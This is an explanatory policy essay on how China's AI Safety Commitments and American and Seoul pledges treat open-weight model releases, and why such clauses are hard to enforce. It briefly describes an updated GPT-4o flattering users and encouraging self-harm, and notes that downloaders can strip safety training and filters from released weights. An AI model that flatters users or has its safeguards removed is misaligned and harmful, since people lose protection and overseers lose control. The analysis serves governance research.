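# Safety requirements for open-source AI in national AI commitments, and why they are hard to enforce

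## What is an open-weight release, and what is a national AI commitment?

An open-weight release is the publication of a trained AI model in a form that anyone can download, run and change. A national AI commitment is a voluntary safety pledge that companies sign at the invitation or with the backing of a government or state body. In December 2024, the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, a Chinese industry body with a secretariat run by a state think tank, issued the AI Safety Commitments. Signatories promise, among other things, to take appropriate safety measures when they open-source a model. Pledges in other countries give open releases less attention or exempt them.

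It matters that the promise is Chinese because most of the capable open-weight models now come from China, including GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 (Hedlin, 2026, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*). Hedlin cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK government's AI Security Institute that leading open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities.

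### Weights, and what a downloader receives

The model behind a chatbot consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a comparatively short program that uses them to turn an input into an output. During training, the developer runs huge amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs become useful. This is the expensive part, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the finished weights costs almost nothing, and anyone who has a copy can run the model and change it without repeating the training.

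A closed model is one that users can reach only through the developer's own service. That service may be an app or an API, which lets other companies' software send requests to the model and receive answers. The weights stay on servers the developer owns or rents. Some closed services also let customers fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, but the customers never hold the resulting weights.

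An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. People often call such models "open source", and the pledges use the same term, but open source in the strict sense requires much more. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has also written one for AI. It requires developers to release the weights, the complete code used to train and run the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Developers may withhold data they cannot share, provided they describe it in full. The terms of release must also let anyone use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose.

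Few well-known models meet that standard. Meta's Llama models, for example, come with code for running them but not for training them, and their licence restricts some uses, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not count them as open source. The words "for any purpose" complicate safety pledges, because a developer that forbids harmful uses in its licence arguably falls outside the strict definition, although people in the field disagree about which restrictions are compatible with it. Such a ban may also achieve little. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes despite an explicit prohibition in the licence.

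For most questions about misuse, the difference between open-weight and open-source releases matters less than the argument over names might suggest. Training data and code help outsiders audit or rebuild a model, but someone who wants to run it without supervision, or retrain it for another purpose, needs only the weights. A pledge that uses "open source" loosely for open-weight releases therefore still covers the component that carries most of the risk.

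Someone who downloads an open-weight model typically gets large files containing the weights, the code to run them, a licence and some documentation. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to a model's capability, lists what the recipient can do: fine-tune the model, combine it with other models, alter or remove its safety mechanisms, compress it to run on cheaper hardware, build it into an agent that operates other software, and pass the result on. The recipient can do all of this without the developer's cooperation or knowledge.

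Some open-weight models run on a personal device, but the largest need substantial computing power and expertise. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document by Beijing-based Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, concludes that the misuse risk from frontier open-weight models lies mainly with well-resourced actors. But it adds that one capable team can remove the safeguards and publish the altered model, which ordinary users can then download.

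The same freedoms account for the benefits. A hospital or a bank can run an open-weight model on its own machines and keep sensitive records there. Developers can adapt one to a language that large companies neglect. Researchers can inspect a model's internals instead of just sending it questions, and DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 let independent researchers study the safety of a model close to the frontier. Governments have to weigh any safety requirement for open releases against these uses, which is one reason they have hesitated to write strict ones.

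### Three groups of safeguards

Developers protect a model in several places, and where a safeguard sits largely determines whether it reaches the downloader.

Trained-in safeguards are part of the weights. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, or leave dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it. Provider-run safeguards are separate software and procedures that a provider runs around the model, such as filters on what users type and what the model produces, checks on who holds an account, limits on the number of requests, and logs of past use. Release decisions include testing a model for dangerous abilities before anyone outside the developer has it, delaying publication, giving a small group access first, and withholding the model altogether.

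An ordinary request shows how they work together. Suppose someone has forgotten their home router's password and asks a model for a short program that tries likely passwords one after another. The program is a harmless convenience for the router's owner, but someone could also use it to break into a neighbour's router.

The first safeguard in a closed service is a test of the model's hacking skills, which the developer ran months earlier, before deciding that it could offer the model to the public. When the user's message arrives, the provider knows which account sent it, and an input filter checks the text for signs of an attack. The model's training then influences whether it suggests a factory reset of the router, writes the program with a warning, or declines. If the developer had removed enough material on breaking into network equipment from the training data, the program would probably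 be poor however the user phrased the request, but this is hard to do for hacking because attack and defence rely on much the same knowledge. An output filter checks the reply before the user sees it.

The provider also keeps a record of what each account asks. A single question about a router gives little reason for suspicion, but if the same account asks for the program to run against four hundred internet addresses, the provider may notice the pattern and suspend the account. If the model turns out to help with such break-ins too readily, the provider can change the model or the filters for every user at once.

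When a user makes the same request to a downloaded copy, they type it into a program on their own computer, and the text goes straight to the weights. The model's training still shapes the reply, at least until somebody changes the weights. The developer has no account or log for this user, so nobody there notices the four hundred addresses. The developer may have published a filter along with the model, and careful companies that build on the model may well use it, but using it is optional. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) calls such external tools trivial to disable for anyone who has the model.

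| Safeguards | In a closed service | In a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained-in: refusals, omitted knowledge | Shape every reply; the provider can update them for all users | Arrive with the weights; the user can try to remove them |
| Provider-run: filters, account checks, usage logs | Act on every request | Absent, unless the user chooses to run some |
| Release decisions: test, delay, withhold | The developer can revise them after launch | Final once the weights are public |

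Casper and colleagues illustrate the last row with two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. OpenAI could not do this with gpt-oss-120b, its open-weight model of August 2025, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Hugging Face can take a model down, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes that as a significant barrier to casual bad actors. But people keep the copies they already have, so a developer that releases a closed model's weights cannot later undo the release.

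The difference is less clear-cut than the table suggests, for two reasons. First, many people use open-weight models through a company that hosts them, without downloading anything. That company can run filters and keep logs like any other provider, but only for its own customers and only if it chooses to. Second, attackers still get past the safeguards of major closed models at a high rate, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and Tse and colleagues note that customers have overridden a hosted model's safety training through the provider's own fine-tuning service. However, a closed provider can notice and respond. Tse and colleagues judge safety training to be the only mitigation that still applies after an open release, and users can weaken that too.

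### How a pledge differs from a law

A national AI commitment applies only to the companies that sign it, unlike a law, which applies to every company within its reach and lets a regulator or court punish a breach. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that voluntary measures carry no penalties and that often nobody is assigned to monitor them. A company can decline to sign, sign and do nothing, carry out only the easy parts, or keep its promise in a way that outsiders can't confirm. A signatory can also rewrite its promise without anyone else's agreement. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of weaknesses in AI governance, finds that competition pushes companies to do this, because when one laboratory relaxes its standards, its rivals have a commercial reason to follow.

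The best-documented national example is from the United States. In July 2023, seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House on safety testing, security and public trust. Eight more companies signed in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The government presented the commitments as an interim measure. The signatories intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues came into force, and the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described companies taking steps "now" while the administration worked on regulation.

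After the voluntary commitments, President Biden issued an executive order that imposed reporting duties on developers of advanced AI. President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, but the voluntary commitments, as Wang and colleagues observe, were never undone. This is weak evidence for the strength of pledges, since there is little reason to revoke a promise that carries no penalties. It does show that a binding measure can disappear faster than a voluntary one when it rests only on a president's signature.

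In September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the newest American pledge, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page text that President Trump called "morally binding". It provides for outside evaluators and independent board oversight but refers only vaguely to future laws or regulations (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

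International pledges are also voluntary, but companies from several countries sign the same text, usually at a summit. In the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish protocols for evaluating their models for severe risks and reducing those risks. Four more joined later, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of the resulting documents. A national pledge, unlike an international one, has the backing of a single government that can also pass laws, buy the signatories' products or make it harder for them to operate. This probably gives the pledge some force that its wording lacks. However, a national pledge covers mostly companies with a stake in one country, and model weights can be sent across borders as easily as any other file.

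Governments use pledges despite these defects partly because a pledge takes weeks to negotiate, while a law can take years. Wang and colleagues add that pledges let companies try different ways of reaching the same goal and can align practice across countries with different legal systems. A further reason for open-weight models is that, according to Tse and colleagues, there is no consensus on what risk management they need, so a law that set detailed duties today might well set the wrong ones. A pledge can use a phrase such as "appropriate safety measures", which postpones the decision and leaves it to the company.

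This may be tolerable for a closed model, because a company that judged badly can correct itself after launch. But a developer that signs the pledge and releases an open-weight model has to do its safety work before release, because other people can then modify the model and misuse it on their own machines, and they haven't signed anything.

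## What does China's pledge ask of a company that open-sources a model?

The phrase "appropriate safety measures" comes from the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), which has only one clause specific to open releases. The clause's authorship and the promises around it help show how much it demands.

### Drafters and signatories

The alliance (AIIA) dates from 2017, and its members include many of China's top technology firms and universities, according to New America's *Translation* (2019). The state think tank behind its secretariat is the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), which sits under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. In its report on AI safety governance, *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), CAICT says it drafted the commitments that the companies signed.

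AIIA had already published a draft "joint pledge" on self-discipline in May 2019. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) reports that AIIA's recommendations from 2019 and 2020 became the foundation for Chinese regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. A company that signed in 2024 therefore had some reason to think the pledge's terms might become regulation, although the earlier cases don't show that they will.

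Seventeen companies signed the pledge on 24 December 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). They include DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu (now known abroad as Z.AI), which all publish the weights of capable models. The others were Baidu, Huawei, MiniMax, 01.AI, iFlytek, SenseTime, Megvii, Fourth Paradigm, Ant Group, the security firm 360, ByteDance's cloud business Volcano Engine, China Mobile and an AI subsidiary of China Telecom. Moonshot AI, which released the largest open-weight model so far, Kimi K3, in July 2026, was not among the first seventeen.

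The six commitments cover most of what an AI company does. In Commitment I, signatories promise to name a person responsible for safety, set up a specialist team and manage risk systematically. In Commitment II, they promise to test models before releasing or updating them. Commitment III is to protect training data and users' data, and Commitment IV is to protect the hardware and software that models run on. Commitment V is about transparency. Commitment VI is about research into newer risks, including those from agents and embodied intelligence (AI that controls robots and other machines).

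Much of III and IV applies only when the company runs the model itself. Encrypting users' files and rehearsing break-ins on the company's servers don't protect a copy on someone else's computer. The promise in III to look for data poisoning, where an attacker plants material in the training data to corrupt the model, still matters for open-source models because a poisoned model stays poisoned after download. Otherwise, a signatory's obligations when it publishes weights come mainly from I, II and V.

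### One clause in two languages

In the English text, signatories promise to "adopt appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives". In July 2025 a research network that includes CAICT launched a successor that builds on AIIA's text. Its English version has the same clause with the words "security and" added, and its Chinese version reads 开源时采取相应的安全措施, literally "when open-sourcing, take corresponding safety measures".

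Here 开源 is a verb meaning "to open-source", and 时 means "when" or "at the time of", so the Chinese refers to the moment of release. The English word "initiative" can cover a whole project that runs for years. Suppose a company publishes a model in March and learns in June that a simple trick switches off its refusals. Under the English wording, somebody could argue that the company should warn downloaders, publish a corrected version and ask hosting sites to take down the old one. Under the Chinese wording, the company's safety measures were due in March. The Chinese wording also fits the technology better, because a developer loses most of its control over a model at release.

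The rest of the sentence blurs this distinction somewhat. Signatories also promise to manage risk throughout the development and deployment "life cycle", which could mean the pledge covers some of the work in June after all. But other people do much of the deploying after an open release, and the commitments contain no guidance on how far the developer is responsible for those deployments.

相应的 means "corresponding" or "commensurate". "Appropriate" is a fair translation, but it loses the hint that the measures have to be in proportion to something. The clause doesn't specify what, but the nearest candidate is the safety risk baseline, which comes immediately before it.

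安全 covers both safety and security, which probably explains the added words in the 2025 English. A company could therefore take the easy option of doing only security work and still truthfully report that it had taken 安全措施 (安全 measures). For example, CAICT found that people running DeepSeek's model privately with Ollama, a program for running downloaded models, were leaving a network port open with no password, so a stranger could steal data or crash the service. Fixing that fault is useful, but it does nothing about a user who asks the model to write malware.

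### What the clause leaves undefined

Elsewhere, the commitments list specific measures, such as encryption and access control for data, or penetration tests and an emergency procedure for infrastructure, but they give no examples for open releases. Removing dangerous material from the training data could count, as could publishing a filter with the weights or giving a small group access first. So could a licence that forbids illegal use, which takes almost no effort to add.

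The clause also sets no threshold for which models it covers. As written, it applies to a small speech-recognition model for a washing machine as much as to Alibaba's largest model. The commitments do not define "open source" either, and *Open-Source AI* (2025), a Shanghai Jiao Tong University report, notes sharp disagreement over what open-source AI is. This gap probably matters less, because Chinese usage is broad. CCTV's programme on the Kimi K3 release, *焦点访谈｜开源共享赋能创新 中国AI智惠世界* (2026), compared an open model to restaurant food that the customer can take home, with the weights as the finished dish and the technical report as the recipe. A signatory that published only weights could hardly claim that it had not open-sourced anything. A harder case is a signatory that fine-tunes another company's open model and publishes the result. The clause seems to apply, since this is also open-sourcing,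 but the commitments do not divide the work between the two companies.

Commitment II gives priority to a large model's understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and to its performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. These priorities address risks to customers, such as bad medical advice. The 2024 text does not address weapons, cyberattacks carried out with a model, or people who remove the safeguards from published weights, although these are the main reasons for treating open releases separately.

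Finally, nobody has the job of deciding whether a company's measures were good enough. In the preamble, the signatories accept "the oversight of all stakeholders", without assigning the task to anyone in particular. According to Concordia AI, CAICT followed up by asking signatories to send details by 15 March 2025, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used to evaluate safety. Concordia AI sees this as a sign of serious intent, but CAICT wanted the details to compile good practice, not to rule on whether a particular release fell short.

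The drafters knew that open models were a difficult case. CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a report on AI risk published in the same month as the pledge, observes that governments can write rules for open-source models fairly easily but face great challenges in carrying them out, because the models circulate worldwide. CAICT's 2026 report adds that simple back-end safeguards are hard to apply to open source, since harm arises along a complicated chain of suppliers and users. The pledge's vague wording therefore looks more like a postponed decision than an oversight.

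### The baseline, the tests and the disclosures

In the same sentence of Commitment I, signatories pledge to "proactively define realistic safety risk baselines". A baseline is the highest level of risk a company decides it will accept. The 2025 Chinese text again differs slightly from the English, with "fit actual needs" (符合实际需求) in place of "realistic", and it doesn't specify whose needs. A company could read this as the needs of its business.

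CAICT's 2024 report explains how such a limit should work in practice. The company estimates how likely each risk is and how much harm it would do, then decides how much risk it can accept. It applies safeguards and checks whether the remaining risk is within that level. If a serious risk can't be reduced soon, the company should postpone or cancel deployment. This would make the clause fairly demanding for open releases. "Corresponding" measures would be whatever it takes to bring the risk of publishing the weights below the baseline, and if no measures could do that, the company would not publish the weights.

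That reading depends on where the company sets the limit on acceptable risk, which CAICT leaves to the company. In its report, CAICT ties acceptable risk to the law, industry standards and social ethics, but also to the organisation's own abilities and resources. A start-up with three safety staff might therefore accept more risk than Alibaba, even though a downloader can do as much harm with the start-up's model as with an equally capable one from Alibaba.

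A company may assess its model with filters and account checks running, find the risk acceptable, and then publish the weights without either. A meaningful assessment would test the model as a downloader could use it, including after someone has trained away its refusals, but the commitments don't require this.

The testing in Commitment II includes red-teaming, in which specialists act as attackers and try to make the model misbehave. Signatories promise to do it before a release or an update. Both tests can catch problems in a closed model, but an updated open-weight model reaches only the people who choose to download it, so the test before the first release matters far more. The commitments attach no consequence to a bad result, though a company's own baseline might.

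Under Commitment V, signatories describe a model's capabilities, suitable uses and limitations, and tell the public about potential risks "through model documentation, service agreements, or others". A downloaded model usually comes without a service agreement, so most of this information has to go in the model card, the document that developers publish alongside the weights. CAICT points out that companies building on an open-source model often lack technical information about the model and its data, and can only add guardrails afterwards, which do not effectively address risks inside the model. A detailed model card would help these companies, but Commitment V sets no minimum content for one, and signatories do not have to publish their baseline or their test results.

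### Two companies, one model

A hypothetical case shows how much discretion the pledge leaves companies. Two signatories, Redpine and Greywater, jointly train a model that is good at programming, and each then publishes the same weights under its own name.

Redpine's small safety team decides that fewer than one in a hundred answers to a standard set of test questions may contain illegal content, and the model meets that limit. The team spends four days trying to provoke bad answers about law, finance and education. Redpine scans the files for viruses, adds a licence that forbids illegal use, and uploads everything with a one-page model card.

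Greywater spends three months finding out whether the model would let an untrained person break into a water company's control system when existing tools would not. Outside specialists test the model as trained and a copy whose refusals Greywater has removed, because anyone who downloads the model could do the same. Neither version gives an amateur much that free hacking tools don't already provide. Greywater publishes the weights with a sixty-page report.

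| Promise | Redpine | Greywater |
|---|---|---|
| Set a risk baseline (I) | Under 1% illegal answers on standard questions | No major new help for amateur attackers |
| Take measures when open-sourcing (I) | Virus scan, licence terms | Release only after hazard tests on an altered copy |
| Test before release (II) | Four days, in-house | Three months, with outside specialists |
| Disclose limits and risks (V) | One-page model card | Sixty-page report with methods and results |

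Both companies can claim to comply with every line of the commitments. A critic might object that four days is not rigorous testing, or that a virus scan doesn't correspond to the risks of a model that can write attack code. Redpine would reply that its measures correspond to its baseline, which concerned illegal answers, and nothing in the commitments settles the argument. Greywater's three months of work produced knowledge about the model that other people can check and use, but did not make its copy any safer, because the two releases contain identical files.

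Suppose instead that the tests had shown the altered copy could guide an amateur into the control system. Greywater's baseline forbids releasing such a model, so publishing it would break the company's own promise. Redpine has never tested for this problem, so it can publish the same weights without breaking any promise. Once it does, Greywater's restraint protects nobody. When companies set their own baselines, a company with a demanding baseline is more likely to violate it, and also loses business to a rival with a weaker one.

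A signatory with no safety team, no testing before release and no documentation would still plainly be in breach. The pledge requires a company to have a safety process but lets the company decide how thorough that process must be.

### Singer's explanation for the clause

Singer concludes from shared language that the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made in Seoul seven months earlier, directly inspired the Chinese text. The Chinese drafters added the line on open source and more on data and infrastructure. They left out the central element of the Seoul text, which is that companies name redlines (levels of danger they will not cross) and plan what to do if a model reaches one.

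Singer connects the pledge's line on open source to the market, because open source is where Chinese products such as DeepSeek's compete especially well abroad. He suggests that redlines are missing because the government wants AI to boost the economy and does not want to appear to overregulate again after its crackdown on technology companies in the COVID years.

The wording supports him, because the clause covers how a company open-sources a model, which presupposes that it will. The timing also fits. By late 2024 Alibaba and Tencent already had open-weight models that Singer ranks among the world's best, so the drafters had an industry to consider even before DeepSeek's R1 made headlines in January 2025. Still, he infers the motive from the text and the circumstances, without testimony from the drafters. CAICT's 2024 report suggests another motive, compatible with his, since a flaw or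 bias in a popular open model can spread quickly through many countries. An industry that hopes to sell abroad also has commercial reasons to worry about that.

### The 2025 Framework and the Open-Source Safety Initiative

CAICT and several partners presented a revised text, the *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (China AI Safety Commitments Framework, 2025), at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. It bears the name of CnAISDA, a network of universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks that describes itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. CAICT is a member.

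The first five commitments are almost the same as in 2024, and the open-source clause remains, with the same gaps. In Commitment VI, companies now pledge to assess how people could abuse AI in frontier fields and to prevent abuse "in high-risk scenarios". This replaces the 2024 passage on bias, agents and embodied intelligence. A new Commitment VII covers international cooperation, including sharing experience in identifying and reducing risks, along with public education and training.

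The new wording on abuse matters for open releases even though it does not mention them. In 2024 a company could argue that "corresponding" measures only had to correspond to errors and unreliable answers. The 2025 text makes it harder to leave deliberate misuse out of the assessment. But it does not name the high-risk scenarios, so a company still chooses which ones to examine. Redpine could examine phishing emails and leave out the water company scenario.

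It is less clear who is committed to the new text. CnAISDA's members launched it, and CAICT promised to work with the signatory companies to implement it through disclosure and testing. But in its January 2026 report, CAICT counts signatures under the December 2024 commitments, presents the Framework as a further step towards consensus, and mentions no later revision of the pledge.

Two days after the Framework, at the same conference, CAICT launched a separate Open-Source Safety Initiative for Large Models. Its partners included Ant Group, the British Standards Institution and UNIDO, the United Nations agency for industrial development. City News Service's *Open-source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025) lists the initiative's four principles: establish safety standards, secure open-source infrastructure, encourage responsible use and promote inclusive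 international collaboration.

The first principle comes closest to filling the gap in the pledge. If there were an agreed standard for open releases, an outsider could compare Redpine's four days with it. But the call for standards implies that the existing ones are inadequate, and the principle does not supply the missing tests or limits. The participation of a United Nations agency and a British standards body suggests that CAICT wants any eventual standard to be usable outside China, which would suit models that people download everywhere.

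### What the national governance framework adds

A different part of the Chinese state has gone further in describing the risks. TC260 is a standards committee under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024), the first version of the national framework, warns that a security flaw in a foundation model can pass to the models that others build from it. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that developers adapt for particular uses.

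TC260 released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on 15 September 2025. It grades risks on five levels, from low to extremely serious, according to where people use a system, how intelligent it is and how widely it operates (SESEC, *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*). The committee also gives open-source models much more attention than before. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call this the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. One risk is a familiar concern, that fine-tuned models inherit the flaws of the model they are built on, and those flaws can now spread to a large number of models. The other is that open foundation models make it easier for criminals to train "malicious models".

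TC260 thus names a danger that the pledge leaves out, but its remedy is only that developers should better assess how flaws spread from foundation and open-source models. Sheehan and Singer find this unsatisfying. Such an assessment would do little about a criminal who deliberately retrains a sound model.

In the framework's section on weapons, TC260 suggests a more useful measure, which is to keep sensitive material on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of the training data. Developers can do this before release, and downloaded copies of the model will then lack that knowledge too. The "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" that TC260 suggests to guard against a loss of human control would not reach a copy on someone else's machine. A signatory looking for corresponding measures could filter its training data as the framework suggests, although the pledge doesn't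 require it.

Version 2.0 is not binding either. Sheehan and Singer expect Chinese authorities to turn it into technical standards and rules fairly quickly, as they did with parts of the first version. Ten days after its release, TC260 was looking for organisations to help draft a standard on grading risks. If the committee also wrote a standard for open releases, the word "corresponding" in the pledge would refer to specific requirements, which it currently does not.

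Chinese officials have mostly encouraged more open releases in 2026. At the 2026 World AI Conference, President Xi put openness first among his proposals for global AI governance and encouraged open source, CCTV reported. In July, the industry ministry told an Asia-Pacific ministers' meeting in Chengdu that downloads of Chinese open-source models had passed ten billion, and a senior official said China encourages open-source AI projects and will keep lowering technical barriers, according to 祝 (2026), in *APEC数字和人工智能部长会议通过成都声明，加强安全治理协同*. CAICT would have to issue any stricter reading of the clause, and it answers to the industry ministry, which wants more companies to publish their models.

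## How do other national pledges treat open releases?

Neither the White House commitments of 2023 nor the Seoul commitments of 2024 contain a clause like China's on open-sourcing. Whether they cover a release of weights depends on general terms, such as "deploy" and "frontier", which fit closed services better. A company can therefore sign, publish a capable model's weights, and argue with its critics about whether its promises applied. The newest American arrangements mostly leave out open releases.

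### The White House commitments of 2023

Under the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, seven companies committed in July 2023 to treat the unreleased weights of covered models as core intellectual property. They agreed to give access only to staff whose jobs require it, watch for insiders who might leak the files, and store the weights securely to "reduce the risk of unsanctioned release".

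This is a promise to prevent theft. It does not restrict deliberate releases, because the company decides which releases it authorizes. The public would get the same files whether a thief or the company put the weights online, but only the theft could involve a breach of the promise.

Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, quote a further promise to release weights "only when intended". The phrase does not appear in the July text, and it would add little, since every deliberate release is intended. Ee and O'Brien point out that the announcement gave no details of how companies should decide whether to publish weights. They find this unsurprising because the signatories disagreed. Meta had let people download some of its most advanced models, while most of the others were more reluctant to do so and some had raised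 concerns about misuse. Meta would probably not have signed a rule strict enough to change anyone's behaviour.

The promises on testing are more specific than China's. For every major public release of a new model in scope, companies promise to arrange red-teaming by their own staff and by outsiders. They also promise to give "significant attention" to biological, chemical and radiological risks, and to whether the model can hack, control physical systems or copy itself. Redpine, the hypothetical company that spent four days asking its model about law, finance and education, would have broken this promise if its model was in scope. The promise would have required outsiders to check whether the model could help with an attack on a water company.

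But if the outside tester had found that it could, Redpine could still have published the weights. As Ee and O'Brien observe, the commitments do not explain how test results should affect the decision to deploy. They also do not specify whether outside experts will test the final version or an earlier one that may change during further training, and they do not require testing a copy that someone has modified to stop it from refusing requests.

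Signatories also promise to publish a report on each significant new release in scope, covering the safety evaluations, the model's limitations and the results of adversarial testing. They may withhold details of dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible. Redpine's one-page model card would probably not meet this commitment either.

All these duties depend on which models they cover. In July the signatories limited their promises about particular models to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text's examples of that frontier include GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2, all closed models.

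The word "current" is ambiguous. If it refers to July 2023, the threshold stays at GPT-4's level, and almost any serious open-weight model released today exceeds it. If it refers to the date of each release, the promises apply only to a model that beats everything already available. Leading open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, so they would almost never be in scope on that reading. For example, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, was stronger than the GPT-4 of 2023 but weaker than closed models OpenAI already offered. OpenAI had therefore promised external red-teaming and a full public report for it only if "current" means July 2023.

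The eight companies that joined in September signed a different version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, in which the benchmark for a new model is the signatory's own most advanced one. This removes the argument about the industry frontier, but it lets a company with a powerful closed model publish the weights of its second-best model without having to run any of the tests, while a start-up whose best model is fairly weak has to run them each time it improves on that model, even if the new one could do little harm.

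The White House called the commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations, which may have made it easier to leave open release undecided.

### Does publishing weights count as deployment?

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit. AGORA's archive copy of the text, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists the first sixteen signatories. They include Meta, Mistral AI and Zhipu, all of which have published the weights of capable models.

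Signatories promise to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable unless adequately reduced. They also promise to explain publicly how they chose the thresholds, give examples of situations that would cross them, and assess each model before deploying it. If no safeguards can keep the risk below the threshold, they promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". This is much firmer than anything the White House obtained in 2023, because a bad test result has a consequence. However, the text doesn't define "deploy" or mention open releases.

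Publishing weights is arguably not deployment. In software, deploying a program usually means putting it into service, and with an open-weight model the downloader often does that. The drafters also knew that companies release weights, since they refer twice to protecting "unreleased model weights", but they wrote "deploy" rather than "release" in the promise to hold back a dangerous model.

A company that took this view would still have to explain its promise not to "develop" such a model. It probably could, because companies may define thresholds partly by deployment context. Suppose Greywater, Redpine's more careful partner, sets its threshold at giving amateurs serious help in attacking a water system. Its model could give such help, but account checks and filters in its closed service keep the risk below the threshold, so Greywater may develop the model and run the service. If it then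 uploads the weights, the risk rises above the threshold because nobody has to use the filters. Greywater has still kept its promises if uploading does not count as deployment.

Publishing weights is better read as a form of deployment. Excluding it would make little sense in a pledge about severe risks, and other parts of the text count against doing so. Signatories have to consider "foreseeable use and misuse", and misuse by downloaders is easy to foresee. The promise also covers deploying "a model or system", which suggests that a company can deploy a model without building a finished product around it. Most importantly, some of the signatories were known for publishing weights. If publication fell outside the pledge, its strongest promise would not cover the most consequential decision these companies make, and somebody would presumably have said so in the text.

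On that reading, the Seoul text is stricter for open releases than for closed ones. Companies promise to monitor whether their safeguards are still adequate and to add more if needed. A closed provider can do that after launch, but a developer that publishes weights must be confident before release that the risk will stay acceptable, even after others have altered the model. This requirement is not explicit in the text, and a company that assessed its model only with all safeguards running could claim to have followed the procedure.

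The definition of "frontier AI" could also let developers avoid the commitments, which apply only to highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". An open-weight developer whose model is half a year behind could argue that the model falls outside this definition. Zhipu, now Z.AI, would have some trouble arguing this because it helped write a risk management framework for what it called frontier open-weight AI. But a company could make the argument in good faith about most open releases, including some that are more dangerous than the leading closed models were when the pledge was signed.

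Each company also sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors", including its home government "as appropriate". Redpine could set a very high threshold, but it would have to publish and justify it, which China's commitments do not require for a safety risk baseline. Under the Seoul text, it also "should be possible to assess" whether a company has crossed its thresholds. An outsider could compare Redpine's threshold with Greywater's, and both with the published test results.

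Zhipu also signed the Chinese pledge, which complements the Seoul commitments. The Chinese pledge calls for measures that match the level of risk when a company open-sources a model, but it does not state that level. The Seoul commitments require a stated limit on severe risk but do not make clear whether that limit covers open-sourcing. A company that took both seriously would have to show that its measures keep the risk of an open-sourced model below a published threshold.

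### The American review of 2026

The United States now has a voluntary arrangement under which the government itself examines some models before release. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed officials to design it.

The order concerns models' hacking ability. Officials were to develop a classified set of tests and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. A developer can ask whether a model it is still building does. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The early access is meant to help protect critical infrastructure, for example by letting banks or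 utilities find and fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers have the same model.

Trump specified that nothing in that part of the order authorises a mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models. "Publication" and "distribution" are natural words for uploading weights, but the order doesn't mention open-weight models or treat them separately.

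Officials presented the resulting framework to companies at the White House on 4 August. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three people familiar with the policy who said that it would not apply to open-source or open-weight models. The administration has not published the framework, so its scope is known only through such accounts. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites reports that the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk. A source who knew about the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk".

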